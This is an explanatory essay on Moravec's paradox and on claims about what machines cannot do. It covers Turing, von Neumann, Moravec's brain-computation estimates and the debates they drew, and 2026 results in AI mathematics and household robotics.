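# Moravec's Paradox and Claims About What Machines Cannot Do

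## What it means to say that a machine cannot do something

A limit claim is a statement that machines cannot do a particular thing, whether ever, with present methods, or before a given date. People have made such claims about chess, translation, driving and other tasks for as long as there have been computers, and machines have since done many of those things. The best-known generalisation about which abilities come late is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are easy to automate, while perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard to automate.

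One claim about the limits of machines that was overturned in 2026 concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. In May, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) called it a fortress that nobody had expected AI to invade. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had produced with Claude, the company's large language model (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the proof the next day.

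The day after that, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). In September, the robot maker Figure had published results from a test in which humanoid robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, they finished the whole job in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. That is fast progress, but LeCun's claim still stands, because the robots had practised these chores elsewhere and an eight-year-old can do many other tasks.

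Whether a new capability refutes a claim that machines cannot do something depends on what the speaker meant by "cannot," and so does what the refutation would show about the next such claim. Without knowing what each speaker meant, we can't group the two cases together and assume that every such claim, including LeCun's, will eventually be refuted.

### Three kinds of limit claim

The boldest kind of claim is that no machine could ever do a task, however people built it. One working machine would refute it, but no number of failures would prove it. The physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) explains the logic behind this in *Probability Theory*. If A implies B, then finding B false shows that A is false, but finding B true only makes A more plausible. Here A is "no machine can do X" and B is "this machine will fail at X". Each failure therefore supports the claim a little, and how much depends on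 which machines people have tried. A thousand failures by machines of one design are weak evidence about a different design.

A few claims of this kind have been proved, so the only way to refute them is to find a mistake in the proof. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) discussed the standard example, his own theorem about questions that describe a computing machine in full and ask whether it will ever answer "Yes" to any question. Any machine that tries to answer such questions will answer at least one of them wrongly or not at all, even with unlimited memory and time. The theorem does not show that there is a single question no machine can answer, and Turing pointed out that another machine may well answer the question that the first could not. He also observed that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the same limitation.

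Few common claims about what machines cannot do have a theorem behind them, and most are better read as claims about present methods. Such claims are harder to refute than they look. In February 2026 the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams said, in Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026), that "at least at the moment" AI was not so good at creative leaps or at problems far outside the kinds already solved. Only evidence about the systems of February 2026 could have refuted that, for instance if someone had found a way to get a creative leap out of one of them. What a new system did in November has no bearing on her claim, so anyone who quotes her as a sceptic proved wrong by later events has misread her.

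A claim about a whole method is easier to refute, because it also covers future systems of the same type. A mathematician writing in The Indian Express' *When machines do math* recalled having assumed, when ChatGPT was new, that language models could retrieve information but were incapable of original mathematical thinking, and suspected that many colleagues had assumed the same. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but those were specialised theorem provers, so the result was not evidence against a claim about language models. A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think, working entirely in ordinary language, scored at gold-medal level. That result did bear on the claim, though the contest's setters already had the answers to its problems. Then in May 2026 one of OpenAI's reasoning models found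 a counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified it and wrote it up. By then the assumption was plainly false. A defender could still reply that a 2026 model no longer uses the same method as the first ChatGPT. That reply is hard to rule out, because nobody had fixed in advance what counted as the method, but it removes most of the original claim's content.

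The third kind of claim says that machines will not do something before a given date. Only success before that date can refute it, and unlike a universal "cannot", it can come true simply because the time runs out. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, a column in The New Indian Express, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao surmised in October 2026 that nobody should expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, and that it would then take people and machines together, with a new kind of AI and new mathematics. If the column reports Tao's view fairly, the claim was refuted about a month later. Other dated claims only look refuted. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* recounts how the roboticist Benjie Holson devised a set of challenges for humanoid robots, believing that home robots were 15 years away, and robots beat the challenges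 within months. Holson has good reason to shorten the estimate, but it has not been refuted, because it concerned robots that people keep at home rather than robots that can pass the challenges.

All of this assumes that people agree on what counts as doing X. They mostly agree about proofs, since someone has to find a proof only once. Even then, a strict reader might ask who found it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, so a claim that no machine would prove the hypothesis *without human direction* still stands. Agreement is harder for beds and towels. It is unclear, for example, whether a robot that finishes 56% of its trials "makes beds". When the research group Epoch AI assessed what autonomous robots can do, it considered each task's reliability, speed relative to a person, cost,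 and transfer to new surroundings. If a claim about what machines cannot do specifies none of these, both sides can keep maintaining that they are right.

### Turing's "arguments from various disabilities"

These confusions are old. In the same 1950 essay, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing discussed a family of objections in which the objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but says that no one will ever make one do X. His deliberately mixed examples of X included being kind or friendly, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly, making mistakes, and doing anything really new.

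Turing noted that people usually offer no support for the claim that a machine cannot do something, and he explained where he thought such claims come from. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, all ugly, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. The person concludes, mostly without noticing, that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is therefore silly. The sample is too small and comes from one place. He thought many of the limits people had noticed came from the tiny storage capacity of the machines they knew, and he read the complaint that machines lack variety of behaviour as only a complaint about storage.

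Turing's diagnosis is a good one, but it only removes a bad reason for believing in a limit and does not show that there is no limit. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. The diagnosis also applies to admirers of his who argue that machines will overcome the next objection because they have overcome every past one. They too are generalising from a limited sample, which may over-represent the claims people found easiest to test.

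Turing then treated several of the items separately because they were different kinds of objection. "Machines cannot make mistakes" confuses two meanings of "mistake". An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault, which an idealised machine by definition never has. An error of conclusion is a false output, and any machine that draws general lessons from limited evidence will produce some. Turing thought it might be possible to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but that it would be idiotic to try. The item mattered to him because it affects others on the list, such as whether a person and a machine could be friends in the way two people can.

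Turing's most useful observation is that many claims that a machine cannot do X are disguised arguments about consciousness. Describing a method by which a machine could do X usually fails to impress the objector, because any such method must be mechanical and therefore seems "rather base". The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had given an example in 1949, when he demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and dismissed the mere signalling of feeling as an easy contrivance. No performance could meet that demand. A person who says that machines cannot write poetry, and means that nothing a machine writes would count, is making a claim about inner experience, which new capabilities cannot refute.

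### Von Neumann's challenge

Jaynes was in the audience at Princeton in 1948 when someone asked the mathematician John von Neumann whether a mere machine could really think. Von Neumann replied that if the questioner would tell him precisely what a machine cannot do, he could always make a machine that did it.

The challenge is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on what "precisely" means. If it means a full account of the steps to take, the challenge is nearly trivial, because such an account is almost a program already. If it means an exact description of the *result*, the challenge fails. "Tell me, for any machine, whether it will ever answer Yes" is an exact description, and Turing's theorem rules out a machine that does it. Jaynes allowed exceptions for operations that nobody can describe in detail or that could not finish in a finite number of steps. He answered worries about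 undecidable problems by pointing out that the human brain does think. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts that a physical object can think at all, but it gives no reason to believe that brains escape the theorem.

Von Neumann's written version, in his lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, is more careful. It rests on a result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had modelled the nerve cell as a simple switch that fires when enough of its excitatory inputs fire together and none of its inhibitory inputs does. They proved that a finite network of these switches can produce any behaviour that someone can define completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann concluded that nobody could fully describe a function that no mechanism could perform. He then raised two difficulties that still apply.

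One practical limit is the size of a computation, and so the number of steps it takes. Formal logic accepts any finite number of steps, even one that would outlast the universe, but people who build machines cannot ignore the number. Von Neumann estimated that a fast computer might need 10¹² operations for a typical problem, at a time when engineers called a telephone relay excellent if it failed about once in 10⁹ operations. At that rate, the computer would make about a thousand errors per problem.

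This sense of "can" leaves out how long the machine would take, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. A competent student could spend an afternoon writing a program that generates every possible string of Lean code, shortest first, and stops at the first one that Lean accepts as a proof of the hypothesis. We now know that a proof exists, so the program would certainly find one, but even for a proof of a few hundred lines it would have to try far more strings than there are atoms in the observable universe. In von Neumann's sense, then, a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis as soon as Lean existed, but knowing this would not have helped anyone forecast when a proof would arrive.

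His second difficulty was whether people can put every kind of behaviour into words. One can describe triangles with straight sides, then add those with curved or incomplete sides and those suggested only by shading, but the list grows longer and vaguer. Recognising triangles is also only a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of that ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. If he was right, an objector in 1948 who said that no machine could recognise a face could not have met the demand for precision, because the precise description would have arrived together with the machine, but this would not have made the objector wrong.

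### Hand-written programs, learned networks and benchmarks

That is roughly what happened, because engineers found a way to build machines without writing the description first. Early AI programs were symbolic, meaning that people wrote down the symbols and the rules for manipulating them. The Logic Theorist of 1956, by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a three-volume attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Such a program can do only what its programmers have managed to express as rules, and writing the rules is slow. Turing, who wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, estimated that sixty people might write a program to imitate human conversation in fifty years if none of their work was wasted. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

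A learned neural network is the modern form of that idea. It consists of many simple units with adjustable numbers on the connections between them. A training procedure gives the network examples, or lets it act and scores the outcome, then shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and nobody writes a rule for how to fold a towel. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a system in which one network takes in data from the robot's cameras and fingertip touch sensors, along with measurements of its posture, and outputs commands for every joint in the body. A large language model learns in a similar way from text, and often images, by predicting what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model produces text, and with the right software that text can operate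 other programs, which is what people mean by running it as an agent.

Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, which changes how anyone can support a claim that a machine cannot do something. A programmer can often point to the rule that a symbolic program is missing, but usually the only way to find out what a learned network can do is to try it.

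Researchers therefore compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Williams made her remark about creative leaps as she and ten other mathematicians were launching a benchmark called First Proof. They chose ten research problems they had recently solved but not published, and encrypted the solutions so that no model could have trained on them. They released the problems on 5 February 2026 and promised the answers for 13 February. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who initiated the project, complained to the Harvard Gazette that technology companies favour results they can score automatically and often recast research questions into forms that current systems can answer. A company that does this may refute a claim that machines cannot answer the recast question without refuting the same claim about the original.

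## What Moravec claimed

Moravec claimed that machines would gain human abilities in a surprising order. He expected them to do everything that people do, much of it within a few decades, although people often quote his paradox as a claim about what machines cannot do.

He came to this view by building robots, first as a student at Stanford and from 1980 at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mobile Robots*, Moravec (1984) recalled that the first AI programs had played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, almost on the first try. Researchers then connected cameras and mechanical arms to more powerful computers running larger programs, and with luck these machines could find a block on a table and grab it. The Stanford Cart, a camera-equipped robot on wheels, took about five hours to cross a large room because its program computed for 15 minutes before each one-metre move. In his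 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox.

That contrast is usually presented with two other ideas of Moravec's, and the three need separate names because one can be wrong even if the others are right. The ordering thesis is that machines gain abstract reasoning early and perception and movement late. Moravec had earlier described the late group more broadly. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he wrote that computers are at their worst at what is most natural to humans, and gave seeing, hearing, language and common-sense reasoning as examples.

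Moravec used evolution to explain why perception and movement are harder for machines than abstract reasoning. Natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them extremely well and are hard for a machine to match. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it poorly and a machine can match them much more easily.

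The computing-power thesis is that machines lacked human abilities mainly because their computers were far too weak. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". Someone could accept Moravec's order of which abilities are hardest for machines but reject this thesis. Robots might be clumsy because nobody knows how to program them, in which case faster chips alone would not help.

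### Minsky, Brooks and Newell

Other researchers made similar observations in the 1980s. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that people are least aware of what their minds do best. This helps explain why programmers found it so hard to write rules for seeing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said early researchers had equated intelligence with things that highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and calculus, and had ignored what a four-year-old does without effort. In response, he built robots that sensed and acted without reasoning.

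Allen Newell, co-author of the Logic Theorist, used the word "myth" when describing an earlier dispute among researchers, though he has a reputation as an early critic who called the idea a myth. His history of the field's intellectual disputes (Newell, 1983) describes how research split between 1955 and 1965. One camp wrote programs that solved problems, and the other built systems that recognised patterns such as letters and speech. The problem-solvers considered recognition intellectually trivial. Newell wrote that, because of this attitude, "a myth grew up" that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and that the functions people share with animals were very difficult. According to the myth, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was an add-on.

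Newell was writing five years before *Mind Children*, so he was not answering it. His word "myth" suggests that he thought little of the belief, but the passage offers no evidence that it was false. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described the disparity as a shock to researchers in the early 1970s, when they attached cameras and arms to their reasoning programs. If Newell's account is right, one side of an academic rivalry already believed in the disparity before those experiments. That would not make the experiments worthless, but it would mean that the ordering thesis began partly as a claim about whose research mattered.

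### The argument from raw power, and McCarthy's reply

Moravec's computing-power thesis predates his famous 1988 contrast. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared human vision with the PDP-10, a computer that many AI laboratories used. A tightly written program on the PDP-10 would need about 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to a picture of a million points. Moravec estimated that the visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 such operations every second, which made the computer 1.6 million times too slow. He then divided this figure by roughly ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He also estimated, from the number of neurons in the brain and how often they can fire, that the whole brain had about a million times the computing power of the PDP-10.

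Moravec thought this gap was distorting the whole field. He compared AI to aviation, where a plane with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but with enough power "a shingle will fly". He wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", meaning programs that succeed by using a lot of computing, and that researchers were wasting years looking for methods that needed less computing and might not exist. He expected prices to fall so quickly that in about ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing to match a person.

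John McCarthy, who directed the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, set out his objections the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. Both remarks imply that the missing ingredient was ideas, though McCarthy allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in processing power.

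He called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and supported this with an argument about vision. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture fully, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he had a brute-force solution to vision, he could have run it on a single photograph.

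McCarthy's objection is a good one, because nobody in 1976 had the correct program, and a shortage of computing power makes a correct program slow without making it wrong. But Moravec had the better account of how people would find the correct program. He had argued in the same essay that more power would let them compare rival schemes by experiment. A researcher who waits 44 hours for each picture can try about 200 pictures a year, and the learned networks that later came to dominate AI needed far more trials than that.

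McCarthy did not dispute the hardware forecasts themselves. Ten years later he advised Harvard University Press to publish *Mind Children*, and in his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called its extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". But he wanted Moravec to be franker about the book's wishful thinking.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

By then the ten years had passed, and no computer matched a person. Moravec argued that this was because AI researchers had never received the extra computing power, which he measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). In the mid-1960s they had worked on machines costing about $10 million, in the 1970s on machines costing $1 million, and by the late 1980s on $10,000 workstations. Computing got cheaper at about the same rate, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS in both 1960 and 1990. After that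 the power available doubled every year, and Moravec pointed out that machines were suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country. Chess was the main visible exception to the earlier stall. Chess programs had improved steadily throughout because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) found a weakness in this evidence in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. Progress had followed the speed of the machines in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought speed was the limit there, and had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Moravec's examples therefore came from the fields where his thesis was most likely to hold, and they are weak evidence about other fields.

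Moravec replied that most human competence is unconscious and needs huge amounts of accumulated knowledge as well as computing power. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would supply that knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but maintained that under existing circumstances computing power determined the rate of progress. He hoped that a large commercial robot industry would gather the knowledge, but did not otherwise explain where it would come from.

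### The 1998 estimate, step by step

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing power would be enough, starting with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It was one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, and engineers had written programs that did a similar job for robots. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the retina "a kind of Rosetta stone" for relating nervous tissue to computing.

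The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It does this about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

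The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so if the rest of it computes as much for its size, matching the whole brain takes:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100,000,000 MIPS

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

The first line is sounder than the second. Moravec compared the retina's output with a program's, so he did not need to know how a neuron works. When a commentator objected that he had ignored structures inside the cells, he replied that their contribution, if any, was already included in the retina's output. The figure would be too low only if the retina also produced results that nobody has noticed. However, the figure of 100 instructions describes the programs of the time, and a more efficient program might need fewer.

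The step from retina to brain is much weaker. Moravec scaled by volume, and the dimensions he gave for the retina (under a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick) imply a ratio of at least 30,000, so his figure of 100,000 is a rounded one. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, commenting in 1998, preferred to count neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina and gives between 1 and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that his correction would raise Moravec's estimate, but it lowers it.) Moravec defended volume by arguing that evolution can use the same resources for two small neurons or one twice the size. He conceded that the retina is untypical because it has to be thin and transparent. This may have forced evolution to pack its computing tightly, which would make his figure for the brain too high, or it may have ruled out better designs, which would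 make the figure too low.

Sandberg also made a rough estimate from the connections between groups of neurons in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS. Estimates made by reasonable methods thus differed by a factor of 10,000. Moravec's own figures had also changed. His 1976 estimate was a million PDP-10s, or about 1 million MIPS. In 1988 he put the brain at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS, using the same figure for the retina as in 1998 but a multiplier ten times smaller. A later investigation for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which drew on more than 30 experts and four methods, concluded that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough. That is ten times Moravec's 1998 figure, although an arithmetic operation and an instruction are not quite the same unit.

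Such errors affect the date less than one might expect. A mistake of a factor of 10,000 shifts it by about 13 years if computers double in power every year, as they did in the late 1990s, and by about 27 years if they double every two years.

Moravec's forecast of raw speed was fairly accurate. Nvidia's fastest gaming card of 2025 performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, numerically equal to 100 million MIPS, though only on work that it can split into many identical pieces. Memory has lagged behind his forecast. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, and the card holds about one three-thousandth of that.

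### The Deep Blue check

Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips to examine 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed roughly 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He considered it plausible that Kasparov, perhaps the best player ever, could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth.

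But nobody had measured that efficiency. Moravec got one-thirtieth by dividing one of his figures by the other, and judged the result reasonable. If he had put the brain at 10 billion MIPS, as Sandberg did, he would have needed an efficiency of one three-thousandth, which would have sounded reasonable too. In his own essay, he put a person's general-purpose calculating ability below a millionth of a MIPS, which means that people doing sums use their brains with an efficiency of less than one part in a hundred trillion. The efficiency for chess could be almost anywhere between that and 100%, so the idea of efficiency barely constrains the answer.

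The 3 million MIPS figure also reflects Deep Blue's method, which was to search an enormous number of positions. A program that chose its moves more cleverly could play as well with less computing power. At most, the check suggests that a brain is not much less powerful than Deep Blue, and even that assumes that Kasparov's way of choosing a move took at least as much computation as Deep Blue's.

### The flooded landscape

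The same essay contains Moravec's best-known image, a "landscape of human competence" in which the height of the ground represents how good people are at a task by an absolute standard, regardless of effort. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, theorem proving and chess are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Computer performance is water slowly flooding the land. It began to cover the lowlands about fifty years earlier, when machines replaced human calculators and record clerks, and it had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec wrote that at that rate the peaks would be under water within another half century, or by about 2048.

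Moravec expected machines to eventually match every human ability in this landscape. He reasoned that computers are universal machines, able in principle to run any program, so they are not inherently better at some tasks than others. His "difficult or impossible" of 1988 was about the methods of the day, which is one of the kinds of limit claim set out earlier. People who cite the paradox to show that robots will never have good hands contradict Moravec, who gave a rough date by which they would.

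Moravec's predicted dates changed more than the order in which he expected machines to match human abilities. In 1978 he drew an analogy with the pace of evolution and concluded that there ought to be truly smart machines by 2010. Twenty years later he still placed movement and social skill last, but expected machines to match them by the middle of the twenty-first century.

Moravec also argued that early computers seemed powerful because people compared them with human brains at arithmetic, which brains are very poorly organized to do. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he imagined a mad designer who rewires a human brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second. That brain would outperform early computers at arithmetic by a factor of a million.

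Moravec pictures computing power as a flood rising over a landscape of tasks. The flood has only one level at a time and nothing else rises, so a task's height determines when machines will reach it. If machines mastered one task decades before another of the same height, or a high task before a much lower one, the picture would be wrong, and changing the predicted dates would not fix it.

### The forecast of 2000

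In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) applied these ideas to the future of AI research. He compared three routes to human-level machines: improving reasoning programs, which search rules and facts that people have written down; simulating nervous systems in detail; and building robots that see and move, and adding abilities in roughly the order in which animals evolved them.

Moravec thought the robot route, then the underdog, would play the largest role. Reasoning programs were superb at tasks that people can consciously explain, but most of what the mind does is hidden from the person doing it, so nobody can write it down. A conscious calculation also involves only a few symbols, whereas the processes beneath it involve billions of noisy nerve signals. Moravec predicted that reasoning programs would become more useful in the coming decades but would still lack "comprehensive verbal common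 sense", let alone an understanding of sights and sounds. His example was Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand, whose builders had expected to need over a hundred million logical sentences. He expected that brain simulation would not get there first either, because it is usually easier to build a circuit that does something than to work out how an existing one does it.

Moravec expected robots to develop in generations, and in *The Universal Robot* he had already assigned each one a decade. Robots with the brainpower of a reptile would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients between 2000 and 2010. Robots that learned like small mammals would follow by 2020, and robots that rehearsed their actions in an internal model of the world by 2030. Between 2030 and 2040, engineers would add a reasoning program to such a robot and produce a machine with most human abilities.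 By 2000 the schedule had slipped, but the generations were in the same order, with reasoning last.

The first step went roughly as he expected, and robot vacuum cleaners that find their own way around a home are now ordinary products. The later steps came in a different order, with fluent language and reasoning arriving first, in machines that had never walked across a room. Large language models learned to converse on almost any subject and to answer everyday questions about objects and people, and in November 2026 Claude supplied key steps in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two months earlier, Figure's robots still often failed to finish their household chores.

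### Which thesis this damages

A defender of Moravec can point out that his forecast was about reasoning programs, and that a language model is not one in his sense because nobody wrote down its common sense as rules. Read literally, his prediction about hand-written programs has held up. So has his reason for it, since training can pick up from text a great deal that no programmer could have put into words. Moravec even described part of the method in 1998, when he expected large computers at a factory to process big sets of training examples and copy the results into many smaller machines.

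This defence works for Moravec's sentence but not for his forecast. He was predicting which route would succeed first, and his candidates did not include a network trained mainly on text. In 1991 he had listed neural networks among the fads that produce a showcase demonstration and then stall on real problems. At the end of his comparison in 2000, he asked whether pools can be "filled surface down", meaning whether a machine could start with the conscious, verbal surface of thought and acquire the depths afterwards. He doubted it. Language models come close to being an example, although many now learn from images too.

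Of Moravec's claims, the ordering thesis has held up worst, though only in its broad form. Chess and theorem proving did come before household dexterity, as he predicted. His mistake was to group language and common sense with seeing and moving in his 1978 list, and to expect machines to acquire common sense through robots. In his 1998 flood metaphor, machines can discuss any subject as intelligently as any human only once the water covers the highest peaks. One could argue that language belongs in the foothills because it is far younger than vision, which would leave the evolutionary explanation almost intact. But Moravec did not place it there, so this later revision cannot count as a successful prediction.

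The evidence for the computing-power thesis is mixed. Training a large language model takes far more computing power than any laboratory had in 1976, as Moravec would have expected. This counts against McCarthy's hope that the machines of the day might be enough. But computing power cannot explain why language came before dexterity, because robot makers can buy the same training chips as everyone else. They could not buy a record of human movement comparable to the text people had already written. In Figure's own test, its robots did far better with a model that had learned from recordings of human behaviour, which shows how much such a record matters. This is much closer to Hanson's view that some problems need faster machines and others need knowledge.

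## Why skills that people find easy might be hard to build

Robot makers lack a large record of human movement, but children learn to walk and pick things up without one. Moravec's explanation was that evolution had already done most of the work. It has four premises:

1. Seeing and moving are old skills, so natural selection has acted on them for much longer than on reasoning.
2. Selection has made people extremely good at them.
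3. People find a skill effortless when selection has made them extremely good at it.
4. Engineers find such a skill hard to copy.

If all four are true, machines will gain last the skills that people find easiest.

### Testing the premises

Few people dispute that perception and movement evolved long before language and abstract reasoning. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) dates the first vertebrates to about 500 million years ago and modern humans to within the last few hundred thousand years. Like Moravec, he inferred that language and reason might be fairly easy to build, "provided that the neural foundation is solid", and he recommended aiming for the intelligence of a mouse first. Language models have since learned language without a mouse's ability to get around, so that foundation was unnecessary,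 at least for a machine that could learn from human writing.

Selection improves a skill only if the skill is valuable, so even a very old skill may be poorly developed. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, pointed out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argued that an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, so selection hardly acted on the skill until human culture took off. Moravec had made a similar point about arithmetic in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, calling calculation irrelevant to our ancestors' survival.

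The theory also requires that there was room for improvement. If evolution found the best possible design for an eye early on, the next few hundred million years added nothing. Erdil acknowledges this and cites the poor performance of AI systems at some tasks as evidence that evolution kept finding better designs. That is weak support, because this poor performance is what the theory is supposed to explain.

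The third premise leaves out practice. *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) reports that infants take about 2,400 steps in an hour of free play, and that new walkers fall a lot. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* estimates about 9,000 steps a day. Adults find walking effortless after years of this, and they don't remember the falls. Reading also becomes effortless with practice, although writing is only a few thousand years old. Selection probably prepared infants to benefit from so much walking, but we can't tell from the feeling of ease how much of a skill came from selection and how much from practice.

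The most doubtful premise is that engineers have to copy the brain, since aircraft designers did not have to copy birds. Zador answers that a plane flies faster and higher than a bird but cannot dive into water and catch a fish. He thinks people want machines to do the things humans do, and that this requires a machine built much like a brain. That may be true of a machine that has to do everything a person does, but it is less convincing for single skills, and vision is a good counterexample.

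The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, notes that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, but stopped after 2012 or 2013, when learned networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children*, and Narayanan attributes the delay to the late adoption of graphics chips for AI. Vision is about as old and as valuable to animals as movement, so age and value cannot explain why machines learned to recognise a cup long before they could reliably wash one. A defender of the evolutionary explanation can reply that recognising objects is only a small part of seeing, but the explanation gives no way to predict which part of an old skill will be hard.

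### The genome and the learning method

Erdil's version of the explanation starts from how much information the genome can hold. Recording the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of one of four kinds, which takes two bits to specify. Its capacity is therefore at most:

3,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 6,000,000,000 bits = 750 megabytes

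Erdil puts the size of the human genome at 400 megabytes and Zador at about one gigabyte, but the difference hardly matters because describing the brain's connections would take at least 100,000 times as much. Erdil concludes that evolution could not have stored what an adult brain knows. It could shape the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest.

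He then compares this learning with the training of AI systems. He estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the brain's training takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 were trained with at least as much computation and far more data. Erdil argues that they would have been superhuman if they had also learned as efficiently as the brain. They were not, so the brain must have better methods for at least some tasks. He expects it to have them for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction.

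The weak step in this argument is the inference that a small genome stores little except a learning method. Zador makes much the same calculation but argues that most animal behaviour is innate, because a genome can hold short rules for wiring a brain that has particular abilities from the start. A colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of a related species still dig the burrows of their own species.

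Zador later helped test whether such compression could work. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to generate the strengths of those connections from about 2,000 numbers. The generated network recognised 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a random network and 98% for a fully trained one. With a genome about a thousand times smaller than the network, the score was still 79%.

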